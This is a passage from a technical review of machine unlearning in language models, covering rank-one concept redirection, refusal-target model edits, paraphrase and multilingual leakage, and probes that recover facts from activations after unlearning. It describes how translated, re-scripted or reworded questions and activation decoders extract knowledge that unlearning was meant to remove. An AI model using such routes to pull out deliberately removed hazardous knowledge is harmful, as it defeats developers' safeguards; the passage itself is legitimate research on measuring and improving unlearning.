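Ye and colleagues took a different approach to forgetting that doesn't depend on the form of the question. A user can ask about Stephen King in countless ways, but the model has to recognize him each time. Their method, Rank-One Concept Redirection (ROCR), changes the weights so that the model treats King as someone or something else.

It relies on earlier findings about how models recall facts. As a model processes a name, its attention layers gather information about the person at the last token of the name, and the feed-forward layers that follow add facts about them. ROCR edits one matrix $W$ in an early feed-forward layer in three steps:

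1. Run five sentences containing "Stephen King" through the model, record the activation that enters $W$ at the last token of the name, and average the results into a vector $k_f$. The original output for this activation is $v_f = W k_f$.
2. Run sentences containing the replacement, such as "Donald Trump", and average the hidden states at that name into $h_t$. The new output for King should be $v_r = v_f + (h_t - h_f)$, where $h_f$ is King's own hidden state.
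3. Change $W$ so that $k_f$ leads to $v_r$ and other activations keep their old outputs.

Their formula for the change simplifies to

$$\Delta W = \frac{(v_r - v_f)\,(P k_f)^\top}{1 + \lVert P k_f \rVert^2}$$

The matrix $P$ keeps only the directions that ordinary text doesn't use. Ye and colleagues estimate these directions from 100,000 Wikipedia entries. The edit changes the output for an activation only to the extent that the activation overlaps with $P k_f$, so the outputs for most text should stay the same. If the squared length of $P k_f$ is 99, the output for King moves 99% of the way to its new value.

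The edit uses no questions, refusals or training, and takes 21 seconds, compared with up to 40 minutes for DPO. The table shows the percentage by which the edit lowered the probability of the correct answer, first on the forget set and then on the retain set, when the replacement was a prominent person.

| Model | Plain question | Fill-in-the-blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
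| Llama-3-8B | 71.47 / 3.47 | 59.62 / 7.82 | 24.50 / 3.13 | 28.72 / 1.83 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.99 / 7.24 | 44.89 / 6.43 | 18.67 / 1.94 | 22.21 / rose 3.25 |

On Llama, this is more forgetting than GA, NPO or either refusal method achieved on any form, with far less damage to the retain set. On Mistral, NPO lowered the fill-in-the-blank and spelled-out scores further but damaged the retain set much more.

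Forgetting is still uneven. Llama still assigns the correct letter a probability of 54%, compared with about 25% for guessing among four options. Removing the training format therefore doesn't remove all the dependence on question form. One possible reason is that a multiple-choice question includes the answer among its options. The edit changes how the model processes "Stephen King" but not "Carrie", so the title may still lead the model to King. Reversed questions would test this, but the benchmark has none.

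The replacement is easy to vary because the rest of the procedure stays the same. Ye and colleagues replaced the people to be forgotten with Donald Trump, Apple's Tim Cook, the novelist Haruki Murakami and Augustin Chaho, whom they chose for his obscurity. Forgetting improved almost exactly in order of the replacement's fame, perhaps because the model has learned more about famous people and that knowledge overrides the original more strongly. The video game *Minecraft* and an avocado worked slightly less well as replacements, though *Minecraft* still did well.

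When Ye and colleagues asked for King's first published novel, the model redirected to Trump answered *The Art of the Deal*, the one redirected to *Minecraft* answered *Minecraft: The Island*, and the one redirected to Cook replied that "Stephen Cook" was not a novelist but the head of Apple. In effect, each redirection uses false answers as targets, and those answers are consistent with each other because they all come from one real entity. Redirection can also produce false statements about two real people at once, as when the Trump version said King was "later known as Donald Trump".

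Ye and colleagues then tried two replacements that aren't concepts. One is random noise, scaled to the length of the original hidden state. The other is a refusal vector, which they found by searching for the change to King's representation that makes the model most likely to refuse across a set of prompts about him. Both made the model forget well. The noise was slightly weaker than the other replacements, perhaps because it disrupts recall without giving the model anything else to say. The refusal vector beat the standard version on some question forms and did best on plain questions, but its effect varied more across forms. Redirecting to a real person gave the most consistent results and disturbed the retain set least.

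This is the best direct evidence that refusal targets themselves cause somewhat narrower forgetting than other targets. The pattern resembles that of refusal fine-tuning, even though there was no fine-tuning and the weight edit was the same. The effect is much smaller than the gap between rejection tuning and NPO. It may also come from the prompts used to find the refusal vector, since prompts written as questions would make question format a possible cause again.

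### Refusals written in as edits

Model editing methods are meant to change one answer, such as the name of a president, and leave the rest alone. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used these methods for unlearning by making a refusal the new answer. It compared five of them with gradient ascent, two variants of gradient ascent with a retain loss, and DPO.

The tests on rephrased questions used 40 general-knowledge questions that Llama-2-7B-chat already answered well, reworded by GPT-4. The scores are ROUGE-1, which measures the share of words in the true answer that appear in the reply. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.82 on the full set of general-knowledge questions.

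| Method | Trained wording | Rephrased | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 |

The last four are editing methods, and all were given the same kind of refusal for the same questions. But their scores on rephrased questions range from 0.01 to 0.80, so the way a method stores the refusal has a large effect on the score.

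GRACE keeps its edits in a separate table of keys and values. A reworded question probably fails to match the stored key, and the model then answers almost as well as before. AlphaEdit rewrites a matrix inside the model under the same kind of constraint as ROCR, and it lost only 0.06 when the wording changed. ROME also rewrites a matrix, but 40 edits in a row broke the model, so its apparent breadth is not meaningful.

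AlphaEdit's low scores don't mean that it taught the model to refuse well. When asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, the edited model replied "204 years ago." The target may have caused this odd reply, because Li and colleagues picked a stock "I don't know" sentence at random for each question.

They therefore compared stock refusals with refusals that the model wrote itself. Before the edit, they gave the model instructions and examples and had it decline each question while mentioning its subject, for example by saying that it can't provide information about *Pride and Prejudice*. On a scale where 1 means that no words of the true answer appear, the self-written refusals raised AlphaEdit's score on rephrased questions by 0.108, to 0.90, and WISE's by 0.075, to 0.52. Twenty people also rated how well the replies fit the question on a scale from 1 to 5, and their ratings rose by 0.23 for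 AlphaEdit and 0.39 for WISE. Ratings of trustworthiness rose by 0.13 for AlphaEdit and fell by 0.23 for WISE.

This experiment is unusually relevant because it changes only the text of the refusal and tests it on unseen wordings. A refusal that names the subject probably helps because the model has to identify the subject to produce it. The gain is modest, though, and smaller than the gap between WISE and AlphaEdit. The forget set had at most 80 questions, so a rise of 0.1 could come from a few of them.

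Because one refusal can serve many questions, Li and colleagues also rescued ROME and a related method, MEMIT, by joining five questions into one and attaching a single refusal, which reduced 80 edits to 16. On the sum of the forgetting and retain-set scores, where 2 is perfect and a broken model gets 1, ROME reached 1.622 and MEMIT 1.632, compared with 1.636 for AlphaEdit and 1.123 for DPO. These scores come from the wording used in the edits, so they don't show whether a refusal attached to five questions also extends to new wordings of each.

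### More wordings of the same fact

The experiments that vary the training material most carefully use untargeted methods, which have no replacement target. They are therefore only indirect evidence of how the choice of material affects unlearning when the target is a refusal or a false answer.

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, first taught models facts about invented people, which let them control the exact sentences that a model had seen. One benchmark has 862 facts about 100 people, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father." The other is an extended version of TOFU. They then removed some of the facts with one of three kinds of forget text:

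- **Exact:** the same text from which the model had learned the fact.
- **Single:** one new description of the fact.
- **Multiple:** several new descriptions of it.

They used gradient ascent and a task-vector method, which trains a copy of the model to memorize the forget text and then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original. They scored the models on paraphrases that appeared in neither the learning nor the unlearning data.

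Their measure plots how much retained knowledge remains against how much forget-set knowledge remains as unlearning gets stronger. The area under this curve is 0.5 when both fall at the same rate and approaches 1 when only forget-set knowledge falls. The table averages their results over eight combinations of model, benchmark and unlearning method.

| How the model learned each fact | Exact | Single | Multiple |
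|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Several descriptions | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Unlearning with several descriptions did at least as well as unlearning with a single new one in 15 of 16 comparisons, but the average gain was only about 0.03. The wording the model had learned from matters about as much. Wu and colleagues found that models that had learned from several descriptions unlearned at least as well as the others in 44 of 48 comparisons. These results and the JensUn runs suggest that adding reworded versions of a question helps a little at best.

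The TOFU part of these results deserves less weight because the model had little to forget on unseen paraphrases. After learning each fact from one description, it gave the answer a probability of 0.99 on the learned wording but only 0.12 on the paraphrases. On the other benchmark, the starting probabilities were between 0.39 and 0.47.

The arrangement of facts in the learning text had a clearer effect on collateral damage. When a model had learned from biographies that mixed facts to forget with facts to keep, the score was usually near 0.5, meaning both kinds disappeared together. The score rose by 0.09 to 0.14 when Wu and colleagues built the biographies from separate one-fact sentences, and it also rose when they removed everything about a person instead of selected facts. This matters for real models because they learn about people mostly from prose that mixes many facts, and developers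 usually can't change that prose afterward.

### More languages

Translating a question changes it far more than rewording it does. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) tested forgetting in 174 combinations of language and script. They fine-tuned three families of small models on invented facts in each of 27 languages, one language at a time, then trained each model to forget the facts in that same language. They used three methods that have no replacement target: gradient ascent with a retain loss, RMU, and SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO.

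They stopped each run at the first point where at least 95% of the knowledge was gone in the training language, because a method that has forgotten more will usually look broader. The table shows the percentage of the knowledge that was gone. A value of 100 matches a model that never learned the facts, and a higher value means that the answer became even less likely than in such a model.

| Method | Training language | Question translated | Question and answer translated | Share of other languages with 90% gone | Knowledge left in the worst language |
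|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2 | 91.0 | 81.8 | 30.0 | 49.2 |
| RMU | 100.2 | 91.1 | 63.5 | 18.0 | 75.4 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 99.7 | 96.4 | 110.5 | 71.1 | 26.2 |

Translating only the question recovered little of the unlearned knowledge on average. With SimNPO and RMU, also asking for the answer in another language recovered much more. Untargeted losses such as SimNPO penalize the answer's tokens, and a translated answer has different tokens, just as the letter B in a multiple-choice question differs from "Carrie". Refusal training never trains on the answer's tokens and depends on recognizing the question, so it might fail when the question changes instead, but Skow and colleagues didn't test this.

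In some cases, which the averages don't show, forgetting depended sharply on the form of the question. Hindi speakers write in both native script and the Latin alphabet. Skow and colleagues unlearned facts using questions in Latin letters and answers in native script. For one question about a fictional author's main genre, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to under 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in native script.

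Across 16 runs with two models and two methods, forgetting was consistently much stronger when the test used the same script as the training. The runs had no replacement target, and the expected answer was identical in both scripts. A refusal target therefore can't explain the narrow forgetting, and training on questions in a single form is enough to produce it.

Differences within one language were smaller. Skow and colleagues compared many kinds of English paraphrase and found that questions with a changed modal verb left the answer most accessible after SimNPO. But these questions also drew out the answer best before unlearning, so their rank isn't evidence of a weakness specific to unlearning. Stronger evidence comes from questions rebuilt with a subordinate clause or turned into requests, which drew out the answer better than other kinds of paraphrase about 54% of the time before unlearning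 and more than 58% of the time afterward. After unlearning, the correct answer had a probability of 0.827 with the prompt "Tell me the full name of the author born in Baku" and 0.621 with the equivalent "What is" question, which also reordered some details.

An obvious remedy is to unlearn in more languages. Skow and colleagues took models that had learned the facts in six languages and ran SimNPO on different subsets of the six. The table shows the averages over nine models for the share of replies that revealed the whole fact, the share of unreadable replies, and the drop in the probability of answers the model should have kept.

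| Languages in the forget set | Whole fact revealed | Unreadable replies | Damage to retained answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% | 0.129 |
| Best three | 19.6% | 12.9% | 0.105 |
| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% | 0.130 |

Leakage fell by three quarters between the first row and the last, with the model and the loss unchanged. No target swap in the other experiments had nearly as large an effect. The drop overstates the gain somewhat, because unreadable replies rose more than fivefold and a garbled reply can't reveal a fact. The middle row's figure is also inflated, because Skow and colleagues picked the best three languages after seeing the results.

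They then looked for a way to choose the languages in advance. Their method, COVER, takes harmless questions in several languages and measures how similar the model's internal representations of a question and its translation are, compared with the closest question that means something else. This gives a margin $M_{s \to t}$ for each training language $s$ and untrained language $t$. The simplest version scores a set of training languages $S$ by the best margin it offers each untrained language:

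$$F(S) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \max_{s \in S} M_{s \to t}$$

$T$ is the set of languages left out of training. The full version of COVER feeds this score and several related ones into a ranking model trained on past unlearning runs.

Taking the maximum favors a set whose members cover different languages. This helps explain why the three languages that work best separately can work poorly together. For Llama, those were English, Spanish and Chinese, and after unlearning in them the model revealed the whole fact in 32.4% of its replies. When COVER chose English, Arabic and Japanese instead, the figure was 25.7%. For Qwen, both choices gave 25.2%.

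On two new sets of TOFU facts, COVER left 7.8% to 27.3% less knowledge in the untrained languages than an average choice of three languages. Aya, one of the three model families, still retained about 29% of the knowledge in those languages with COVER, compared with about 39% with the average choice. On real news articles with human translations, the improvement was only 6.1% for Aya and 2.6% for Qwen when the prompts came from the start of an article, and even smaller when they came from the middle.

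## Why might a model learn to refuse a question without losing the answer?

A model can learn to refuse a question without losing the answer because the usual training loss is low once the refusal is likely, even if the correct answer is still the next most likely reply. The same is true of training on a single false answer, so if false answers erase more than refusals do, the reason must lie in what changes inside the model. A plausible explanation exists, but studies that look inside unlearned models have mostly tested methods that train on neither refusals nor false answers.

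### What the refusal loss does to the answer

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the model replies to "What was Stephen King's first published novel?" with a single token. If token $v$ has logit $z_v$, its probability is $p_v = e^{z_v}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$. Cross-entropy toward a target token $t$ is $-\log p_t$, and its gradient on the logits is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_v} = p_v - \mathbf{1}[v = t]$$

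where $\mathbf{1}[v=t]$ is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. Training moves each logit against its gradient. It pushes the target up with a strength of $1-p_t$ and pushes every other token down with a strength equal to that token's own probability.

Suppose a model starts with probabilities of 0.70 for *Carrie*, 0.19 for *The Shining*, 0.10 for *Misery* and 0.01 for "I", the first word of "I don't know". The first training step pushes the logit of "I" up with a strength of 0.99 and the logit of *Carrie* down with a strength of 0.70. Training continues until "I" reaches a probability of 0.95, which leaves 0.05 for the three titles. If only the logit of "I" had moved, the titles would keep their old proportions, and *Carrie* would have a probability of 0.035, about 70% of what remains. The user would see a refusal, but the model would still rank *Carrie* well above the other titles.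 The downward push on *Carrie* would have shrunk to 0.035, so training would have almost stopped acting on it.

The other logits do move, and *Carrie*'s moves most because it starts as the most likely. If all four logits could move independently, *Carrie* would end with 39% of the remainder, *The Shining* with 33% and *Misery* with 28%. The gaps between the titles narrow but never close, because the logits of equally likely tokens change equally. In a real model all the logits depend on the same weights, so both calculations are only approximate.

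The refusal loss is weaker still on real replies because they have many tokens. After the first word, the model is trained to predict each word only in text that already begins as a refusal. It is never trained to complete "Stephen King's first published novel was" with a different ending.

In UGBench, refusal training changed the replies but left the true answers likely, possibly because it lowered the probability of only the first word of each answer. After Wang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to refuse questions about 5% of the TOFU authors, with an ordinary retain loss, the true answers to those questions still had a probability of 87.1%, compared with 14.6% for a model never trained on those authors. If training cut the probability of the first token of a 20-token answer from 1 to 0.035 and left the rest at 1, the length-adjusted probability would be $0.035^{1/20}$, or 0.85, which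 is close to the measured score.

### The same arithmetic for a false answer

The calculation is the same if the target is *The Salt Orchard* instead of "I". The false title rises to 0.95, *Carrie* falls to 0.035 or somewhat less, and the model would still favor *Carrie* on a multiple-choice question that leaves out the false title. Output probabilities alone give no reason to expect training on a single false answer to erase more than training on a refusal.

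The point at which the target departs from a true reply may matter, however. "Stephen King's first published novel was *The Salt Orchard*" opens like a true reply, so the false title competes with *Carrie* exactly where the fact appears. This could help with fill-in-the-blank sentences, which supply the same opening. "I don't know" competes only at the first word. But a refusal such as "Stephen King's first published novel is something I don't know" would share most of this advantage, which may partly explain why refusals naming the subject carried over better to new wordings in the editing experiments.

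### What a penalty and several targets add

DPO, which names both a preferred and a rejected reply, acts on the true answer directly. Let $\rho_t$ and $\rho_y$ be the logarithms of how much the target and the true answer have changed in probability since unlearning began. At the point where the two replies first differ, the terms in $p_v$ cancel, and DPO pushes the target up and the answer down with the same strength:

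$$w = 2\,\sigma\big(-\beta(\rho_t - \rho_y)\big)$$

The table compares this with the other losses. NPO uses the same gradient as gradient ascent, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the answer becomes less likely.

| Loss | Target | True answer | Any other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy toward the target | up, $1-p_t$ | down, $p_y$ | down, $p_v$ |
| DPO | up, $w$ | down, $w$ | no push |
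| Gradient ascent | no target | down, $1-p_y$ | up, $p_v$ |

In the King example, with "I" at 0.95 and *Carrie* at 0.035, $\rho_t$ is about 4.6 and $\rho_y$ about −3.0. With $\beta$ at 0.1, $w$ is 0.64, so DPO pushes *Carrie* down about 18 times as hard as cross-entropy does at the same point. With $\beta$ at 1, $w$ is 0.001, so a confident refusal is nearly enough to minimize the loss by itself. This may be one reason that DPO with refusals hasn't always caused more forgetting than plain refusal training.

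Using several false answers doesn't lower the probability of the true one in this calculation. If five invented titles share the 0.95 equally, each has 0.19. *Carrie* stays at 0.035, which makes it about 5 times less likely than each false title, compared with 27 times less likely than a single one. With ten titles the ratio is under 3, so variety leaves the true answer closer to the top. This fits the finding by Mekala and colleagues that false answers produced almost no forgetting without the penalty. Any extra erasure from variety would have to come from the weights. Sun and colleagues suggest, for example, that dropping a fact might be easier for a model than memorizing many alternatives.

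### Where the lost probability goes

Gradient ascent pushes every other token up in proportion to its present probability, so the model's second choice gains more than its hundredth. Often the second choice is another way of giving the same answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, call this the squeezing effect. (Their theorem prints the gradient with the opposite sign, which is that of ordinary training, but the conclusion they draw from it agrees with the table above.)

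In one of their examples, Llama-3.2-1B still gave away a fact it was meant to forget after NPO on 10% of the TOFU authors. The model had learned that Hsiao Yun-Hwa "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". After unlearning, it replied "She mainly writes in English", even though the probability of the original sentence had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06 and the ROUGE score from 1.00 to 0.20, which made forgetting appear successful.

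To test whether this was typical, they collected a range of replies from the original model, sorted them by likelihood and tracked their likelihood during unlearning. An LLM judge found that the likeliest replies were closest in meaning to the true answers. Both GA and NPO made these replies more likely at first. GA later made them less likely too as the model broke down, while under NPO they stayed likely. The judge also rated NPO's replies much closer to the true answers than those of a retrained model.

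Their remedy penalizes the model's own likely replies along with the original answer, either token by token or as whole sampled sentences. The gain in standard scores was small. On the 10% forget set with the 1B model, the sentence version scored 0.61 overall, compared with 0.58 for NPO and 0.64 for retraining. They argue that such scores don't capture the problem, and their LLM judge preferred the new method.

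Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, make a related argument from entropy. Pushing one token down may simply move its probability to a synonym and leave the model just as certain as before. They flatten the choice instead, by pulling the $K$ highest logits toward a shared low value $c$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{local} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in \text{top-}K}(z_i - c)^2$$

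This method applies only to the first few tokens of each sensitive phrase, on the grounds that a model that can't start the phrase won't finish it. On TOFU's 5% forget set, it scored 0.71 on forget quality, compared with 0.63 for NPO and 0.55 for DPO. All three scores pass the test, so the differences mean little.

The squeezing experiments tracked only untargeted losses, and a target should change the outcome. In the King example with independent logits, refusal training first raises *The Shining* from 0.19 to about 0.25, because *Carrie* loses probability faster than the refusal gains it. *The Shining* then falls to about 0.017 as the refusal becomes more likely. Gradient ascent has no refusal to take up the probability that *Carrie* loses. This is a reason to have some target, but not a reason to prefer false answers to refusals.

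### Refusal as an existing behavior

Chat models can already refuse questions before unlearning, so training on "I don't know" may only link a topic to that existing mechanism and leave the model's recall of the fact intact. Learning to answer *The Salt Orchard* when asked about King is a new behavior, and it may require changing how the model recalls facts about him. This is the main argument for expecting false answers to cause broader forgetting than refusals.

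Researchers have found something like a refusal mechanism in models' activations. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) describes the usual method for finding it, which Andy Arditi and colleagues applied in 2024. The method records activations at the end of harmful and harmless prompts, subtracts one average from the other at each layer, and keeps the vector whose removal reduces refusals most. This vector comes from refusals of harmful requests, though, and a model might use a different mechanism when it claims not to know an answer.

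Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts to compare the two kinds of refusal. Each set had a question the model couldn't know the answer to (often because it concerned something fictional), a request it should decline on safety or privacy grounds, and an answerable version of each. Subtracting the activations for the answerable version from those for its counterpart gave a direction for each kind of refusal.

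At the layer where the directions for safety refusals and ignorance refusals agreed most, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 (1 means identical) in all six models, three of which were ordinary chat models and three of which had extra refusal training. A classifier trained to detect safety refusals also detected ignorance refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on ignorance refusals detected safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy. Adding either direction to the activations generally made models refuse questions they would otherwise have answered, though the effect was strong in Llama and slight in Gemma.

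Son and colleagues conclude that a model selects refusal first and then, in its last layers, the reason for it. They kept only prompts that all six models refused or answered as intended, so agreement between the models could be weaker on less clear-cut questions. They also didn't test unlearned models. Refusal may have several mechanisms, too. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models along 11 different refusal directions and found that the main type of refusal changed with the direction.

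A test on a model that handles images and text shows more directly how a refusal can hide an answer. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, taught Qwen3-VL-8B about invented people with photographs and computed a refusal direction from 32 questions about them. Without changing any weights, they added this direction to the last layer's activations while the model answered 120 multiple-choice questions. The model got none of them right and replied exactly "I don't know" to 92.5%.

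The steered model was then scored on which option letter it ranked highest, so that it couldn't refuse. It chose correctly 45.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% without steering and 25% for guessing. Steering left the weights unchanged, so the model had lost no knowledge. The 18-point drop therefore also shows that a moderate fall in multiple-choice accuracy doesn't prove forgetting.

*Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "unlearning", makes the same distinction in principle. It says that refusal training teaches a policy of refusing, whereas a model retrained without the data might answer in part from the remaining data, or fail without using a stock phrase.

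### Do facts survive inside the model?

If refusals leave recall intact, the answer should still be present in the layers before the output. Wang and colleagues tested this on Harry Potter questions with Phi-1.3B and on TOFU with Llama-2-7B. They read out a next-token prediction at each layer and recorded the rank of the true answer's first token. In the unlearned models, that token rose quickly to a high rank in the middle layers.

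That analysis used models unlearned with gradient ascent, so its result isn't specific evidence about refusals. The answer also still ranked high in the final layers, which suggests that the unlearning was weak throughout, not that the model held the answer internally and suppressed it at the output.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give stronger evidence of a gap between the two. They start with a mathematical point. The model's last step turns its final activations into logits, and adding the same number to every logit changes no probability. If a fact is stored along a direction that only shifts all logits together, the output reveals nothing about it. For a fact $S$, final activations $R$, next token $Z$ and preceding text $C$, they prove

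$$I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S), \qquad I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right)$$

$I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, $\mu_S$ is each fact's average position along the direction, and $N(\mu_S)$ measures how spread out those positions are compared with noise of variance $\tau^2$. The term $\varepsilon$ measures how much a step along the direction changes the logits relative to one another, and it can be zero while the second bound stays large. The theorem assumes a particular kind of noise. It shows that a model can hide a fact this way, but doesn't establish whether unlearned models do.

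In tests on real models, a small decoder was trained on the activations of each layer, using 80% of the forget-set questions, and then answered the other 20%. One question, from a set of news articles, asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John and David Furnish's stag party. After NPO the model answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 of Llama-2-7B gave the correct year, 2005. Decoders also recovered answers on TOFU and WMDP, often where the model's own output showed little or no leakage. RMU, which acts on activations, did well on multiple-choice WMDP questions but leaked especially badly when the decoder wrote free-form answers.

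The decoder may have learned some of this from its training questions, which concern the same articles or the same 20 authors as the test questions. Running the decoder on a model that never saw that material would show how much. The study covered the unlearning methods GA with a retain loss, NPO and two variants, RMU, and SURE, none of which trains the model to refuse or give a false answer.

NPO penalizes the true answer directly, yet the answer remains readable in the activations. This supports the idea that facts survive, but it weakens the argument for false answers just as much. The survival of facts is not specific to refusals, and nothing here shows that false answers would prevent it.

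### Where the explanation fits badly

If refusals only hide answers and penalties remove them, a penalty alone should do most of the erasing. Chen and colleagues tested this by removing parts of their method. The refusal part trains the model to match a frozen copy that is told to say it doesn't know the person and is blocked from predicting the answer's tokens. The other part is an NPO-style penalty on the words that carry the answer. They used a retain loss throughout. The table gives accuracy in percent.

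| Training | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, no refusal allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 61.7 | 64.2 |
| Refusal only | 42.5 | 50.0 |
| Penalty only | 53.3 | 58.3 |
| Both | 5.0 | 15.8 |

Chen and colleagues take the refusal-only result as a sign that abstention can hide knowledge a model still has. But the penalty alone left the answers even easier to recover. Only combining refusal with the penalty worked, and it is unclear why the two help each other so much. The 15.8% accuracy is below chance, which could mean that the model still recognizes the right answer and avoids it. When Chen and colleagues reordered the options so that each answer appeared once under every letter, accuracy was 27.7%, close to guessing.

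Even the combined method did not work equally well on every version of the questions. Accuracy stayed low, at 3.9%, when GPT-5.6 Sol reworded them. On a separate test set with paraphrased questions and altered photographs, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 40.0%, and the overlap between open-ended replies and the true answers fell only from 0.354 to 0.329. The altered photographs are the more likely cause of this weaker result, since rewording alone had little effect.

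Some refusal training also has much broader effects than this explanation suggests. JensUn's "No idea" target stopped the answers on every test paraphrase, and *Unlearning That Lasts* reports the same result with "Don't know that". *RULE* (2025) trains refusals on two kinds of query and relies on reinforcement learning to extend them to paraphrases and indirect references. These cases are still compatible with an existing refusal mechanism. If training connects that mechanism to a subject instead of a sentence pattern, the model could refuse every rewording and still know the answer, and the answers JensUn suppressed did partly return after fine-tuning on unrelated questions. But the explanation doesn't predict how many forms of a question the refusal will cover.

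The claim about false answers has less support. A model could memorize *The Salt Orchard* as the answer to one question and leave everything else it knows about King unchanged. Yang and colleagues make the general point that a single question-answer pair doesn't capture the knowledge behind it. Mekala and colleagues' method hasn't been tested on reversed or multiple-choice questions, which would reveal whether the model had only memorized the pair.

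Sun and colleagues give one example in which training on false content changed recall beyond the trained text, though it damaged a fact the model should have kept. After the name swap, a model that should have forgotten the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach placed his birthplace, the German village of Rantzau, in New York State. They think the model learned this wrong link from a training passage that replaced Germany with the United States. ROCR's edits to how a model represents King also offer mild support for this wider effect, since redirecting him to another person gave more even forgetting than a refusal vector did.

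A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same questions with the same loss, one to refuse and the other to give false answers, and then remove the refusal direction from each copy's activations as it replies. If refusal training blocks the true answers without erasing them, the first copy should give them again and the second should not.
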